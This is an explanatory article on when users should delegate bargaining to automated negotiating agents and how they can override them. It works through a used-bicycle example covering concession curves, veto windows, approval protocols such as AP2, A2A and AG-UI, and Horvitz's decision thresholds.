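# Human override of automated negotiation: when users should hand control to a negotiating agent and when they should take it back

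## What does it mean to override an agent that negotiates for you?

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program makes, answers or proposes offers for at least one side. Such programs trade on financial exchanges and place last-second bids on eBay. Others, such as the research calendar assistant PTIME, have arranged meetings, and agents built on language models now haggle in ordinary prose. The user is the person for whom the program bargains, the agent is the program, and the counterparty is the person or program on the other side. Overriding the agent means stopping, changing or replacing a move it has made or is about to make.

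Overriding a negotiating agent means taking back some of the control it has over the negotiation. People override spreadsheets and thermostats too, but a negotiating agent controls more of the decision. Yu (2016), in *The Impacts of the Relation between Users and Software Agents*, argues that software that bargains for someone no longer plays a supporting role. The person gives up part of the control over both the course of the negotiation and its result.

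### A bicycle, two prices and ten rounds

Every negotiation has one or more issues, the matters on which the sides must agree. In the sale of a used bicycle, the issue may be the price alone, or the price, the pick-up day and whether the lock is included. An offer proposes a value for each issue. The protocol is the set of rules for who may make which move and when a deal is final, and it often includes a deadline. Each side has a reservation value, the worst deal it would still accept.

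Suppose an agent is buying the bicycle. The user hopes to pay $400 and would pay at most $500. The seller will not go below $400, but neither the user nor the agent knows this. They negotiate for up to ten rounds. In each round the agent makes a bid, and the seller either accepts it or answers with an asking price, which the agent may accept. If neither side has accepted by the end of the tenth round, there is no sale.

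At a price of p dollars, the user gains 500 − p and the seller gains p − 400, so their combined gain is always $100. An override that changes the price moves money between them, while one that ends the talks eliminates the whole $100.

Economists call this kind of protocol alternating offers, and the classic analysis is Rubinstein's (1982) *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Suppose each round costs the first proposer a fixed amount c1 and the other player c2. If both reason perfectly, the first proposer gets the whole pie when c1 is smaller than c2, and only c2 when c1 is larger. If the pie is the $100 and the user's side bids first, the price is $400 when a round costs the user $1 in time and patience and the seller $2. With the costs reversed,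 the user pays $499 and keeps only $1 of the $100.

The model assumes that both players know how much there is to divide and that there is no last round. The bicycle sale doesn't fit these assumptions, so it is unlikely to end at exactly $499. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it is one reason to use an agent, because a program loses almost nothing by waiting. A user who steps into every round brings their own impatience back into the negotiation.

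### Three ways of stepping in

What the agent does with its ten rounds depends on its mandate, meaning the goals, limits and permissions the user gives it beforehand. In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes describe a very simple mandate, used in an online marketplace built at the MIT Media Lab in 1996. The user gave a buying agent a date to buy by, a desired price, a highest acceptable price and one of three curves for raising its bid from the desired price to the highest. For the bicycle, the agent would open at $400 and reach $500 only at the deadline. Halfway through, using the simplest form of each curve, it would bid $450 on the linear curve, $425 on the quadratic and $412.50 on the cubic. By picking a curve, the user settles every bid in advance, perhaps without thinking of any of them as a decision.

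An agent following the linear curve raises its bid by about $11 a round over ten rounds. In round five, it is about to bid $444, and the seller's last asking price was $480. The user now hears that a friend bought a similar bicycle for $430.

One option is for the user to change the agent's instructions, for example by lowering its price ceiling from $500 to $460. The agent keeps bargaining, but all its later bids may change, and the seller can learn about the new instructions only from those bids.

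The user could instead replace a single bid, sending $430 in place of $444. If the agent then returns to its curve, it bids $456 in round six. The seller sees a $26 jump from a buyer who had been moving by $11, and may well conclude that the buyer is getting anxious. To avoid this, the designer has to decide whether a replaced bid also counts as a new instruction.

The user can also stop the negotiation and give up on this bicycle. Switching off the agent does not necessarily end the negotiation, because the user might continue by hand, and under some protocols a bid the seller already has remains open.

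Kasbah supported only some of this. Users could change the price limits and the date at any time, and they could require the agent to get their approval before a deal became final, which gave them a veto over any deal it reached. In October 1996 about 200 people used a simplified version for six hours, trading mugs, books and boxes of chocolates for toy money. In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues list functions in that version for creating, modifying and deleting agents, but none that let a user send an individual bid. Offers were also binding, so once the other agent accepted one, both sides were committed and it was too late for a user to override the deal.

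### Ten levels of automation

The best-known measure of how much a machine decides comes from a different trade. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels that run from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the aim was to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or they were not. Critics objected that the levels gave designers no guidance, which the original report had never set out to do. In plain words, with a version of the bicycle agent at each level, the scale looks like this:

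| Level | What the computer does | The bicycle agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | There is no agent; the user writes to the seller |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Lists every possible bid up to $500, plus accepting and leaving |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows two bids and the option of accepting $480 |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends a bid of $444 |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Sends $444 once the user presses a button |
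| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Announces the bid and sends it after ten minutes unless the user objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends the bid and notifies the user |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends the bid and keeps a log that the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sends the bid and reports only what its program rates as important |
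| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Buys the bicycle or fails to, and takes no instructions on the way |

The step from level 5 to level 6 may matter most in a negotiation with a deadline. If the user is asleep, each bid is blocked at level 5, and enough blocked bids will lose the user the bicycle. At level 6, each bid goes through unless the user rejects it within ten minutes. This set time for rejecting a move before it takes effect is called a veto window.

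### What a single level leaves out

Kasbah is hard to place at a single level. With the approval requirement switched on, its agents closed deals at level 5 but made individual offers at roughly level 8, since users could look up which agents theirs had talked to and at what prices. In the October trial, the agents closed deals and then notified their users by pager, which is level 7. A single number for a whole negotiation is at best an average over moves that differ greatly in importance. Bidding $410 in round two risks little, while accepting $495 in round nine commits the user to nearly the most they were willing to spend. A sensible mandate might let the agent act alone up to $450 and require approval above that.

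Control can also vary within one move. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bicycle agent could collect recent sale prices and estimate the seller's minimum without supervision, and still let the user choose each bid.

How much an agent decides alone can also change while it works, in a design called adjustable autonomy. In 2003, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues divided autonomy into self-sufficiency, the capability to manage without help, and self-directedness, the freedom to act. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, applies both dimensions to negotiation and adds a third from later work, support for interdependence, which is the ability to work with others, influence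 them and be influenced by them. Its examples show that an agent can have much of one dimension and little of another. High-frequency trading programs and eBay sniping bots run without human help but follow rules that someone fixed in advance. The agents in research competitions form their own judgments about an opponent but are usually given the user's preferences. Negotiation support systems are built to work with people and leave most decisions to them.

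An override changes an agent's freedom to act but not its capability. An agent that estimates the seller's minimum well may lack permission to accept a price, and the user can grant that permission in a second. Another agent may have permission to accept any price up to $500 but be unable to estimate what the bicycle is worth. The user can withdraw that permission just as quickly, but then needs to know the bicycle's value to make a better decision than the agent.

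More recent scales describe autonomy from the user's side. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. An approver deals only with the obstacles and consequential actions that the agent brings up, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch. Others have adopted the scheme, including the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. The scheme is more useful to designers of overrides than the ten levels because it specifies which controls the user has.

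Feng and colleagues' scale still describes a user and an agent working on a task with no other party involved. The running example in their paper is an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. If the user dislikes a step, the agent can go back and run it again. An agent negotiating for a bicycle cannot rerun round five, because the seller has already read the bid and may have raised their hopes or turned away another buyer because of it. Whether the user can withdraw a bid, and until when, depends on the protocol and on what the seller will tolerate, and neither the ten levels nor the five account for that.

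### Agents or direct control

In the 1990s, researchers argued over whether people should delegate to software or steer it themselves, and a bargaining agent was part of the argument from the start. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, as reported in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces with rapid, incremental and reversible actions whose effects appear at once. One of his examples was a film browser in which users filter a large collection by moving sliders. His main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who can see and predict what the computer does are willing to answer for the outcome. The announcement of the second debate (CHI 97, 1997) summarized this side's view of agents as "what most people want is control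 and a sense of accomplishment".

Pattie Maes, one of Kasbah's two designers, answered that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. Even with a perfect interface for repairing a car engine, Maes would rather leave the repair to a mechanic. In Maes's Kasbah example, a user tells an agent to sell a CD, to ask $12, to go as low as $9, and to hold out until near the end of two months. But Maes added the condition that users, who must be able to turn over control, "must never feel out of control". The control users feel they have can differ from the control the design gives them, and Yu later named the feeling experienced control.

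Maes and Shneiderman ended closer to agreement than they began. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms as long as they stayed beneath a predictable interface. Maes pointed out that they had disagreed partly because they chose different cases. Maes had deliberately worked on problems where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. Shneiderman, asked about cockpits and control rooms, warned that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will disengage it, even when it could have helped them.

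Both worries apply to bargaining. A binding acceptance at the wrong price does more harm than a wrong web page, and it cannot be undone, as direct manipulation requires. But a user who cannot tell why the agent is holding at $420 may also take over just before the seller gives in.

In 1999, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, presented a middle way in which person and program each contribute what they do best when it is most useful. Initiative here means the power to choose the next move without waiting for an instruction, and either party can take it. Marti Hearst's introduction gives the example of AIDE, a program for exploring datasets that suggests analyses unprompted and also follows the user's directions about what to do next. Mixed initiative does not require much autonomy. A bicycle-buying agent that needs approval for every bid can still point out, unprompted,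 that the seller has not made a concession for three rounds, and suggest offering an earlier pick-up day.

Baarslag and colleagues apply the idea to negotiation. They imagine each party as at least one person together with one agent, which does most of the searching for possible agreements and brings them to the person for feedback. They consider it an open question when, how and how often the initiative should pass between person and agent. Each handover needs a control point, a moment when the design lets the user instruct, approve, stop or replace the agent. In the bicycle sale, control points could come at the opening bid, the ceiling, each concession, the acceptance or the decision to walk away. Which of these decisions should the user be able to give up or reclaim, and when?

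## How is control handed over, and where can it be taken back?

A user hands over control by giving the agent a mandate, which must include a way to compare offers, a limit past which the agent refuses them and a plan for making concessions. The user sets all of this before the first bid, often with a few sliders and text boxes. Most later interventions change or suspend part of the mandate. How much control the user can take back depends partly on how much of the mandate the agent has already turned into offers.

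### Comparing offers

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, designed a model for agents that buy and sell services, such as the steps in preparing a quotation for a British Telecom customer. Their agents compare offers with an additive score, a method they took from the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa. Each issue has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A scoring function turns every possible value of an issue into a number between 0 and 1. For an offer x with n issues, the total score is

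V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

Suppose the bicycle buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, the pick-up day 0.2 and the lock 0.1. A price of $400 scores 1, a price of $500 scores 0, and the score falls in a straight line between them. Saturday scores 1 and Wednesday scores 0. Getting the lock scores 1 and going without it scores 0. Then $450 on Saturday without the lock scores 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, while $440 on Wednesday with the lock scores 0.42 + 0.1 = 0.52, so the agent prefers to pay $10 more and go without the lock in order to pick up the bicycle on Saturday.

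The weights act as exchange rates. Each dollar is worth 0.007 points here, so Saturday is worth about $29 and the lock about $14. Few people would guess those figures while moving three sliders, and a screen that showed the dollar values would let the user object before the agent acted on them. In *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues discuss a related remedy, which is to keep an accurate model for the agent's calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user. They also warn that people have trouble stating their preferences and can rank the same outcome differently when it is presented as a loss instead of a gain.

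The reservation value needs similar care. Faratin and colleagues set a limit for each issue separately. With a price limit of $500, the agent refuses $505 with the lock but may accept $495 without it, even though the first offer scores higher on the user's own weights. A minimum total score would avoid this, but it would also let the agent spend more than $500, which doesn't work for a user who has only $500.

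### Three plans for raising a bid

The last part of the mandate is the concession plan. In the time-based rule of Faratin and colleagues, the agent moves from its best price to its reservation value as the deadline approaches, and one number sets the shape of the curve. For the bicycle buyer, with an opening concession of zero, the rule is

price(t) = 400 + 100(t/10)^(1/b)

where t is the round and b is any positive number. With b = 1 the bid rises by exactly $10 a round, starting at $410. (The $11 steps used earlier came from starting at $400 in round one.) The quadratic and cubic curves in Kasbah correspond to b = 1/2 and b = 1/3.

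| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $401 | $410 | $432 |
| 3 | $409 | $430 | $455 |
| 5 | $425 | $450 | $471 |
| 8 | $464 | $480 | $489 |
| 9 | $481 | $490 | $495 |
| 10 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Negotiation researchers call plans with b below 1 "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer, and plans with b above 1 "Conceder".

The plan also determines what the agent will accept. The agent accepts the seller's price if it is lower than the bid the agent would send next. A linear agent therefore rejects an asking price of $465 in round five but would accept it two rounds later, even though nothing about the bicycle or the user has changed.

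The effect of the plan depends on the seller. If the seller follows the same acceptance rule, first asks for $505 and comes down by $10 a round, the b = 2 agent buys at $471 in round five, the linear agent at $460 in round six and the b = 0.5 agent at $449 in round seven. If the seller asks for $465 and never lowers the price, all three agents pay $465, but the most patient one takes four rounds longer than the least patient, and another buyer may turn up in the meantime.

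If a user picks b = 2, the agent will concede $71 of the $100 range by the halfway point, and taking back control in round six will not recover it. With b = 0.5, the agent holds back at first and then raises its bids very fast. It bids $464 in round eight, and a user who checks then may think it will settle near there, but two rounds later it bids $500. Faratin and colleagues note that Boulware tactics presume a narrow range, so that the final offer is close to the first. A designer who lets users combine a Boulware tactic with a wide range removes that protection.

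All three plans reach the $500 ceiling in round ten. Under this rule, the agent will offer the ceiling price if the negotiation lasts long enough. An interface that asks for "the most you would pay" should probably explain this, because many users would think of a ceiling as only a safety measure.

### Rules instead of numbers: the PTIME calendar agent

Preferences about meeting times are harder to express as a curve. When no slot suits everyone, one person would move an existing appointment, another would look outside the requested week, and a third would leave somebody out. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) give this example in *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation* when discussing PTIME (Personalized Time Management), a calendar agent they built at the research institute SRI International. Each user has their own agent. The organiser's agent gathers the other participants' availability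 and preferences, the organiser picks a time, and the invitees accept or decline. People without the agent can also take part.

In PTIME's setting, a negotiation produces two kinds of request. For a request for information, a participant might have to rate some possible times. PTIME could suggest three stars for 9 a.m. on Tuesday, two for 11 a.m. and none for 3 p.m., and add that 10 a.m. would get four. For a request for a decision, the participant has to accept or decline a particular time, and the answer may end the negotiation. The agent could answer either kind of request itself or refer it to its user. A wrong rating does limited harm because the organiser still has to choose a time, but wrongly accepting a time commits the user to a meeting.

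Users would tell the agent how to handle such requests by giving it advice, which Berry and colleagues define as an enforceable constraint on an action in a given situation. Hard advice is an instruction. The agent may ignore soft advice. They sort advice into three types, two of them from earlier work on managing computer systems:

- Authorisation covers what the agent may or may not do, such as never scheduling a meeting after 4 p.m. without the user's confirmation.
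- Obligation covers what it must do when something happens, such as accepting every meeting request from the user's manager.
- Preference ranks the options or actions that remain.

The examples of authorisation and obligation come from Berry and colleagues' list of possible advice, and they conflict as soon as the manager proposes 5 p.m. Berry and colleagues leave open how an agent should settle such conflicts, and whether it should ever override advice. A simple default would be to put a ban on acting alone ahead of a duty to act, since this usually adds only one question. The bicycle agent needs the same default if its user has told it both to accept anything under $480 and to ask before agreeing to a weekday pick-up.

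PTIME also learned by observation, updating its model of the user's preferences after each scheduling choice. The team reported that this improved its ranking of meeting times. They found it much harder to derive rules for acting alone from this model, because observations are noisy and choices depend on context. A user who declines a Monday meeting may dislike Mondays, or that kind of meeting. They proposed that users correct the agent's mistaken inferences and that the agent ask users to confirm what it has learned. For example, the agent might detect that a user keeps declining back-to-back meetings and begin to suggest declining them. After the user had accepted enough of these suggestions, it would decline such meetings itself and notify the user.

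In that sequence, the user hands over control one habit at a time, without anyone writing a mandate. The user should still see when a suggestion becomes a rule. Otherwise they may first learn of the rule from a colleague whose meeting the agent declined.

Fully automated schedulers existed by 2009, but few people used them. Berry and colleagues blamed the systems for trying to bypass the human part of the negotiation and not fitting the unwritten social conventions by which an office arranges meetings. Their position paper does not test this explanation against others, such as poor suggestions or the difficulty of keeping a calendar complete. They had seen the same reluctance to use PTIME, which was only partly automated, and this suggests that leaving decisions to people is not enough by itself. They proposed that the agent work within the messages people already exchanged, and that users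 be able to give it more authority as they came to trust it.

### Changing the mandate during the negotiation

Once bargaining starts, the user influences it through the control points. Yu calls this instrumental control, as opposed to experienced control. In most negotiations, the earliest control point is editing the mandate. The user sees the current limits and changes one while the agent either keeps bargaining or pauses until the edit is complete. Pausing is safer if a bid is due within seconds, because the agent could otherwise send it under the old limit while the user is typing the new one.

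An edit can also have effects the user did not intend. Suppose the linear agent has bid $450 in round five and the user, who is going away, moves the deadline from round ten to round seven. The next bid would have been $460, but with the shorter deadline it is 400 + 100 × 6/7, or $486, which is $26 higher. A designer can prevent this by showing the next few bids with and without the change.

The more serious failure occurs when the user lowers the limit below an offer the agent has already made. For example, an agent on the b = 2 plan bids $471 in round five, and the user then hears about a cheaper bicycle and lowers the limit to $450. In the model of Faratin and colleagues, an offer commits its maker until a counter-offer arrives. If the seller accepts the bid, the user owes $471, which is $21 above the new limit.

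If the seller makes a counter-offer instead, the $471 bid lapses and the new limit applies, but the curve then causes a problem. Recalculated for a range of $400 to $450, it gives a round-six bid of $439, so the seller sees the buyer's offer fall by $32. The seller, perhaps worried about losing the sale, drops to $445. The agent refuses because its next bid is only $442, even though $445 is within the new limit and $26 below what it offered one round before. On the recalculated curve, it would not accept $445 until its round-nine bid of $447 came due.

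A better design would check for open offers before accepting the edit. It could tell the user that a bid of $471 is outstanding and that the new limit will apply only if the seller rejects it. Where the protocol allows withdrawals, the agent could withdraw the bid first and confirm the new limit once the withdrawal succeeds. The seller may accept the bid before the withdrawal arrives, so the protocol needs a rule about which message counts, usually the one that a shared server received first. For the remaining rounds, the agent should stop following the curve. It could name $450 as its final price and accept anything at or below that. The seller would still see the agent lower its offer, but only once, and the agent would not refuse a good price.

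A mandate can also go out of date without being edited. Baarslag and colleagues note that when an agent negotiates for the same user over weeks or months, for example about energy, the user's preferences may change while the agent keeps pursuing the old ones. They recommend that such an agent check its understanding of the user's preferences from time to time, whenever the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden. An agent that renews an electricity contract every spring needs these checks, but one that bargains over a bicycle for ten rounds hardly does.

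### Watching and answering questions

A user who only watches sees the bids and replies without changing what the agent does. By the time a bid appears in a log, the seller has already received it. Watching is useful for control only if the user can also see upcoming bids. An agent with a time-based plan can easily show them because it can list all its remaining bids in advance. This list may also keep a user from taking over merely because a patient agent has barely changed its offer.

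Showing too much detail is also a risk. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, describes a robot display used at NASA's Johnson Space Center in the 1990s. While the robot worked autonomously, the display hid the list of pending steps and the robot's record of the world unless the operator asked for them. When the operator took over, it showed both, because a person who is about to act needs the context. A negotiation interface could likewise show the full history of offers when the user starts to take over.

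In a consultation, the agent asks and the user answers. PTIME's two kinds of request also apply to the bicycle sale. Suppose the seller proposes Thursday, which the mandate doesn't score. The agent can ask how Thursday compares with Saturday and use the answer in every later round. Or it can ask whether to accept $470 on Thursday, but the answer applies only to that offer. The first question is harder to answer but may spare the user several later ones.

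While waiting for the user's answer, the agent can stay silent, send the seller a holding message or keep negotiating about the lock. The usual failure is a late answer. If the user says yes to $470 after the seller has withdrawn that offer or moved to $460, the agent should not treat the yes as accepting the current offer. Each question therefore needs an expiry time and a fallback, such as declining Thursday if no answer comes within the hour. Baarslag and colleagues call for a small number of timely and pertinent questions, but the agent must still decide when a question is worth interrupting the user.

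### Replacing an offer and handing control back

When the user replaces an offer, they see the agent's draft and send a different offer. An agent on a time-based plan then returns to its curve, as in the earlier example of the $430 bid, because it calculates each bid from time alone.

Faratin and colleagues also describe imitative tactics, which copy the other side's concessions. One of them changes the agent's previous offer by the same proportion as the seller's last move. If the user has overridden the agent with a bid of $450 and the seller has just dropped from $485 to $475, the agent multiplies $450 by 485/475 and bids about $459. The user's single override therefore lowers all the later bids too. Their agents can mix both kinds of tactic and shift the weights over time, so an override may have a large effect early on and very little near the deadline. The simplest remedy is to ask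 the user after an override whether it was for that round only.

Some users will go further and bargain by themselves for a while. Roboticists call such an arrangement traded control. The machine does most of the work, a person takes over completely for a difficult part, and the machine then resumes. Kortenkamp and colleagues identified resuming as the main danger, because the robot has no record of what the person has changed or which steps they have finished. For example, a forgotten fastener could make the robot's next movement dangerous.

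Their example comes from a simulated space station. The operator takes over to make the robot's left arm grasp a light, but mistakenly commands the right arm, which picks up a fire extinguisher. The robot's software keeps waiting for the left arm to close. The operator notices and grasps the light with the correct arm. When the robot resumes, it has a record of the extinguisher because the designers had added a visual check of the other arms to that step. From such cases, the team concluded that the machine should keep monitoring while the person works, recheck whatever the person is likely to have affected, and let the person tell it about changes it cannot sense. The project had just begun, and the team had not yet applied the planning part of their software to traded control, so these are design lessons more than proven methods.

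Much of what changes during a negotiation is what the parties have said to each other. Suppose the user phones the seller after round four, offers $455 in cash if the lock is included, promises to collect the bicycle on Friday and then hands control back. The agent has no record of the call. In round five it bids $471, raising its own side's offer by $16 without being asked. It also leaves out the lock and proposes a Saturday pick-up, which breaks the user's promise. The seller may reasonably wonder whether to believe the user or the agent.

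The agent can read messages in its own channel as the user writes them, but the user has to report anything that happens elsewhere. At a minimum, the agent needs each side's latest offer and whether it is still open, any promise about the other issues, anything the user said about their limit, and the time left. If the user told the seller that $460 was their absolute maximum, a later bid of $477 from the agent would show the seller that the user was bluffing. The handover should therefore update the agent's mandate as well as its record of the negotiation.

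The agent could also check with the seller by writing that it understands the offer to be $455 with the lock and collection on Friday. This resembles the robot's look at its other arm, except that the seller has a stake in the answer. A seller who remembers $465 may be mistaken or taking advantage. The user should confirm the terms first, and the agent should send no new offer until the user has done so.

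### Approving, vetoing and cancelling

The last control points are around the deal itself. If the user must approve a deal before the agent accepts it, the agent finds an asking price it would take, say $470, and shows the user the full terms. The agent must not bid again while it waits, because under the rule that an offer lasts until a counter-offer arrives, another bid would release the seller from the $470. It can ask the seller for time, but this reveals that somebody is considering the price. Approval fails when the user is unavailable, or when the seller changes the day and the agent accepts terms that differ from those the user approved.

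Requiring approval for everything wastes attention, and human organisations seldom do it. Baarslag and colleagues give the example of a telephone company's helpdesk operator, who can offer a customer new terms within a fixed range and refers other cases to a superior. The bicycle agent might similarly refer prices above $450 to its user.

With a veto window, the agent shows the user the same terms with a countdown and accepts them when time runs out unless the user objects. Suppose the seller's price stands for ten minutes and the user answers within that time in half of cases. An agent that needs approval loses the other half of the deals. An agent with a ten-minute veto window closes those deals too, but the user learns of them too late to object. A short window and many notifications leave the user with almost no chance to veto.

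In some designs the agent accepts a deal first, and the user then has a limited time to cancel it. The agent must tell the seller that the deal is provisional, or the seller may turn other buyers away.

After the window closes, the user sees a finished deal and can only cancel. The agent can no longer withdraw any of its own moves, but it can ask the seller to release the user, perhaps for a fee, or start a new negotiation to change the terms. Whether the seller can enforce the deal depends on the contract and the law. A "cancel" button that only sends a request should not look like one that undoes a purchase.

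### What current standards require

Companies are now writing some of these control points into shared technical standards. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two modes based on whether the user is present at purchase.

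When the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the merchant signs it. The user then sees the final order and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval contains a cryptographic hash of the signed order, a short code calculated from its contents, so it matches only that order. This guards against the agent accepting different terms from the ones the user approved. The approval screen must run deterministic code, without a language model, because an agent that had misunderstood the order could describe it wrongly to the user.

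A user who will be absent at the time of purchase signs an "open" mandate in advance, with constraints such as the permitted merchants, the acceptable items and a budget. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent must first describe the purchase as it understands it, and the user must confirm both that description and that they want the agent to buy in their absence. When the agent later finds a matching order, it signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. The merchant and the payment firms check the closed mandate against the constraints relevant to them.

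The user can return to the process in this mode too, but someone else may call them back. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or the firm that supplies the payment credentials can return an error for an unresolved constraint, which brings the user back to approve the final order. A merchant who is unsure which bicycle the user meant can therefore insist on asking. The specification also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. A short expiry limits the harm from a forgotten permission, but it does not suit a negotiation that takes a week.

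If an agent makes binding offers to two sellers at once and both accept, the user has bought two bicycles. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that one permission cannot be used to pay for two different orders. This rule covers the payment, but not a promise the agent has already made to the second seller in conversation.

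AP2 leaves bargaining to other protocols. Its constraints can express a reservation value, but an agent that pays $499 under a $500 budget passes the budget check, even if the seller would have taken $420. Anyone who reads the budget also learns how much the user would pay. AP2 puts the budget in the part of the mandate meant for payment firms, not the part shown to the merchant, although a merchant may act as its own payment processor.

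The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, covers the work before the payment. Google released it in April 2025 as a standard way for one agent to delegate a task to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that version 1.0 gives a task nine possible states. Four are final (completed, failed, cancelled and rejected), and two are interruptions in which the agent waits for input or authorisation. An attempt to cancel a finished task produces an error. A2A's *Life of a Task* adds that a finished task can never restart, so any change has to begin as a new task in the same context. Similarly, a user who wants to cancel the bicycle purchase after the agent has accepted needs a second conversation with the seller.

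The waiting state is the natural place for a consultation or an approval, but it doesn't guarantee that a person sees the question. The request goes to whoever delegated the task, and in A2A that is often another agent, which may answer by itself. A2A also treats the working agent as opaque, so the delegating side sees the task's state, messages and results but not the agent's internal plan. If a user's assistant delegates to a specialist bargaining agent, the user might see "working" for three days and no list of planned bids unless the specialist sends one.

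The AG-UI protocol covers the last step, between the agent and the application the user sees. In AG-UI's *Interrupts*, an agent that needs approval ends its current run with an interrupt, and the application starts a new run with the user's answer. A draft of the specification forbids agents from reporting an interrupted run as a success. Under that rule, an agent waiting for permission to pay $470 for the bicycle must not tell the user that it has bought it.

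These protocols can hold a task open until the user replies, but they cannot make the seller wait. The seller may sell a bicycle to another buyer before the user reads the agent's question.

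## When should the agent act, ask or wait?

Asking the user interrupts them and may lose the deal, but an agent that doesn't ask may accept a deal the user doesn't want. Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely the user is to want the deal and how much each mistake would harm them.

### The probability above which acting pays

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, reduced this choice to four outcomes. The user either wants a certain action or doesn't, and the software either takes it or does nothing. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

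value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

The software should act when the first number is larger. Let G be what the user gains when the software takes a wanted action instead of doing nothing, and L what they lose when it takes an unwanted one. The two values are equal when pG = (1 − p)L, so the threshold is

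p* = L / (L + G)

Suppose the bicycle seller makes a final offer of $460, with collection on Thursday only. The bicycle is worth $500 to the user, so they gain $40 if they are free that day. Otherwise they have to pay a courier $100 and lose $60 overall. If the offer lapses, they neither gain nor lose. Accepting is therefore better when the probability that the user is free is above 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6. If the agent estimates that probability at 70%, accepting gains the user $10 on average, while at 50% it loses them $10.

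Doing nothing is rarely worth exactly 0. If the seller's offer is not final and more bargaining would bring the user another $10 on average, the threshold rises to 0.7. If a user without a bicycle would have to spend $20 on buses, the threshold falls to 0.4.

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that helped users of Microsoft Outlook make appointments. Whenever a user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The threshold could rise when a user was deep in other work, because an unwanted calendar window would bother them more, and fall when they were in a hurry, because they would lose more if the program failed to help.

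LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. Users of a bargaining agent would probably find utilities easier, because most people can say whether buying the wrong bicycle is worse than missing the right one, but few could choose a threshold such as 0.6.

### Adding the option to ask

Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action and slightly worse than taking a wanted one without asking. Horvitz showed that this typically creates two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The agent does nothing below the first, asks between the two and acts above the second.

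Suppose a question takes $5 worth of the user's attention and the user always answers correctly, although real users do not. If the user wants the deal, the agent accepts it and the user gains $40. If not, the agent lets the offer lapse. When p is the probability that the user wants the deal, asking is worth 40p − 5 on average. Accepting without asking is worth 40p − 60(1 − p), or 100p − 60, because an unwanted deal loses the user $60. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 5/40, or 0.125. Accepting without asking is better than asking when 100p − 60 is greater than 40p − 5, which means p is above 55/60, or about 0.92.

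The asking range is wide because a question costs much less than a bad deal. An agent that is 90% sure still has a 10% chance of losing its user $60, which is an expected loss of $6. Asking costs $5 and removes that risk.

An email stays in the inbox while LookOut waits for an answer, but a seller may leave before the user replies. If the probability of that is 0.2, asking is worth only 0.8 × 40p − 5, or 32p − 5. The agent should now ask when p is between about 0.16 and 0.81.

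| Probability that the user wants the deal | Accept now | Ask, and the offer stands | Ask, and the seller may leave | Best choice if the seller may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −$50 | −$1 | −$1.80 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −$10 | $15 | $11 | Ask |
| 0.70 | $10 | $23 | $17.40 | Ask |
| 0.85 | $25 | $29 | $22.20 | Accept |
| 0.95 | $35 | $33 | $25.40 | Accept |

The risk of losing the seller barely changes the lower threshold but lowers the upper one by 0.11. Losing an offer hurts only if the user wanted it, so the risk matters most for offers that are probably good. An impatient seller therefore mainly makes the agent accept more deals without asking.

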